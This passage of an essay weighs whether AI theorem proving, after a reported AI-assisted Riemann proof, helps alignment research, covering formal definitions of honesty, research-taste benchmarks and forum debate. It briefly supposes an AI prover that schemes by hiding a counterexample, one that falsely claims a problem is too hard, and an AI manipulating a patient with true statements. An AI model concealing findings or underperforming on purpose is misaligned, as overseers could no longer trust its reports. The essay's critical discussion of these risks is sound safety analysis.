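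People who want proof and people who want deconfusion should therefore value Alpöge's result differently. A user who relies on a guarantee needs the statement to be right and the proof to be valid, but the proof can be unreadable. Someone who wants to stop being confused gains little until somebody explains the proof.

### Writing down the theorem that alignment needs

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis has a simple form. For every *s*, if *s* is a zero of the zeta function, and isn't one of the exceptions, then its real part is 1/2. It is easy to write a sentence about alignment with the same form:

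*For every action open to the AI, if somebody affected by the action would object to it on reflection, then the AI doesn't take it.*

Every term in Riemann's statement already had a definition that mathematicians agreed on, but "affected", "object" and "on reflection" in the second sentence have no such definition. It isn't clear whether people born in 2090 count as affected, or how long anyone should reflect. If the AI helps people reflect, it can influence what they decide to object to.

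Even if we ignore all that, no AI can satisfy the sentence. Suppose two people apply for one job, and each would object, however long they reflected, to any choice that didn't give them the job. The AI has to choose one of them or leave the job empty, so at least one of them would object whatever it does. Changing "somebody" to "most people" removes the contradiction, but the sentence would then allow the AI to do terrible things to a minority if the majority doesn't mind.

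A number theorist can check Mathlib's statement against a textbook. There is no textbook definition of alignment, so people have to judge either version of this sentence against what they want, which they may not know clearly or agree on.

### The case for cheap proofs

A writer on an alignment forum argued in May 2026 that AI's ability to prove theorems is especially good for safety. The writer expected that by early 2027 an AI would settle almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than nearly any human expert. AI was also improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. For a while, then, people's ability to verify AI systems might grow faster than AI companies could make those systems more powerful.

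The writer said that ordinary methods may be enough if alignment turns out to be easy, but that guarantees are worth much more if it is hard, and AI is making them cheaper just when people need them. But the writer thought almost nobody was ready to use $100 million of computing to produce mathematics that would help with safety. An AI model's estimate put total investment in the relevant organisations at $105 million to $145 million, more than half of it in ARIA's programme.

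The forecast about proofs looks good after November. The predicted period of safety is more doubtful, because an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may soon be very good at AI research too. A commenter also asked why theory should help safety more than it helps companies build stronger AI. A full theory of how networks learn, for example, might lead to better ways of training them.

Another commenter made the more basic objection that almost no well-defined mathematical problem, if solved, would help much with advanced AI. In most subjects, turning a messy question into a precise one is most of the work. Economists and physicists have very few precise problems whose solutions would excite them, and the commenter thought that nobody knows a systematic way to produce such problems. The commenter added, however, that a single problem would be enough if it was tractable and solving it made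 a decisive difference. Someone else in the discussion said that alignment needed better concepts more than it needed guarantees.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum discussion about what mathematicians might do now that AI can prove their theorems, offers some support for this. One participant said that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard. The participant's example was reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, which the agent with the two banknotes also has to do. Such situations don't exist, so somebody has to decide what properties they ought to have before anyone can prove theorems about them, and that takes philosophy. A working mathematician in the discussion had the same impression.

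Another mathematician there had opened a public collection of mathematical problems for AI safety. Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of them, in eight research agendas, while the mathematician was writing a survey paper. So AI can supply many precise problems. Nobody in the discussion identified one whose solution would make a decisive difference, but the collection had opened only that day.

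### Testing definitions faster

The writer who started the May discussion largely accepted that alignment needs better concepts, but replied that making proofs easy to produce would help people find those concepts. Researchers could work out the consequences of a definition in minutes and reject the definition if the consequences were absurd. Philosophers could do this with moral theories, and game theorists could work out how players would behave in almost any game they could describe.

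A small example shows why the reply is good. Suppose researchers want to define honesty for an AI that gives medical advice, and they start with the rule that an honest report never makes the listener less confident of the truth.

A patient has a 10 percent chance of having an illness. A test detects it in 80 percent of people who have it, and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of people who don't. If the patient is ill but the test comes back negative, an AI that truthfully reports the result lowers the patient's estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent, which makes the AI dishonest under the rule. A prover would find this counterexample almost immediately.

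The researchers might then require only that reports don't make the listener less confident of the truth *on average*. They could prove that truthful reports of a test result always meet this requirement, provided the listener reasons by the laws of probability. Averaged over both possible results, the ill patient's estimate of the chance of being ill rises from 10 percent to about 52 percent. A healthy patient's confidence in being healthy rises from 90 percent to about 95 percent.

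The new rule also catches a worse case, in which an AI misleads patients by saying only true things. The AI could run three independent tests, mention one negative result if there is one, and otherwise say nothing. If patients take what it says at face value, an ill patient's estimate of the chance that they are ill falls on average from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

The prover has helped a lot. But suppose the AI stops a patient from seeing another doctor by truthfully describing how hurt the current doctor would be. The rule allows this because the patient's beliefs about the illness don't change. Someone would have to notice that the researchers had defined something other than manipulation. No theorem about the rule would reveal this, because every such theorem takes the rule as given.

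The May writer conceded that such results are harder to interpret outside mathematics, and placed problems on a scale of difficulty. Software is at the easy end, since people can often state what they want from it. Properties of minds are at the hard end, and the writer thought it plausible that solving alignment completely would require formalising them. The writer wanted to build tools for problems in between, such as explaining how a neural network's parts work together. ARIA's tools for eliciting and auditing specifications are a start on the easier half of the scale.

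The writer also assumed that the AI prover wasn't scheming. A scheming prover might find a counterexample to a bad definition and not report it.

### Can AI find the right question?

If AI could supply the concepts as well as the proofs, the shortage might not last. The Riemann proof is ambiguous evidence. From a very early analysis, Tao thought it appeared to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, and Torres cites a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through the proof. Claude could therefore draw on concepts that people had spent generations developing, and alignment has far fewer of these. But the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas" in the proof, and until mathematicians have understood it, nobody can say how deep those ideas are or how many came from Claude.

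*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests something closer to choosing a question. The researchers gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with what people published in those areas in 2026. It found that the models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely reached the same concrete approaches.

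Under that comparison alone, a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss, so the researchers also asked experts to rate the AI proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were furthest behind on expected success and closest on presentation. Those whose ideas appeared in no human paper were rated lowest, so in the experts' opinion, the models' unusual ideas were mostly weaker.

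*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well an AI can predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers said they were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The AI model Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well on 92 pairs about one time in 25.

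Even after discussion, and after dropping every pair that people felt unsure about, experienced researchers would still disagree with the preferred answer nearly a quarter of the time. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By contrast, when Rubinstein ran six proof checkers on the shorter Riemann proof, all six accepted it. The proposals in *TASTE* were also for experiments, which eventually produce results that people can argue about, whereas a proposed definition of manipulation may never produce anything so clear.

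In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) is much more hopeful about automating safety research. He argues that, luckily for safety, AI became superhuman at research before it gained broad autonomy in the world. Claude worked on a very hard problem for a long time without causing trouble, and an AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

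The agents that hacked other companies that July make the lucky order look less secure than Snider suggests. He also doesn't think Alpöge would have noticed anything wrong if Claude had said that the Riemann hypothesis was too hard for it, which counts against his own case. Once Claude did produce a proof, other people could check it. If an AI explained a network's billions of features, no existing checker could certify the explanation. People would have to judge it themselves, and they would do so about as well as the researchers in TASTE judge proposals.

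A commenter replying to Snider suspected there is no robust kind of alignment to discover. On this view, a superhuman alignment researcher would report that alignment, in the sense people need, doesn't exist. That would be extremely useful to know before a first critical try. An AI might be able to prove it, but only after somebody had written down what "alignment, in the sense people need" means.
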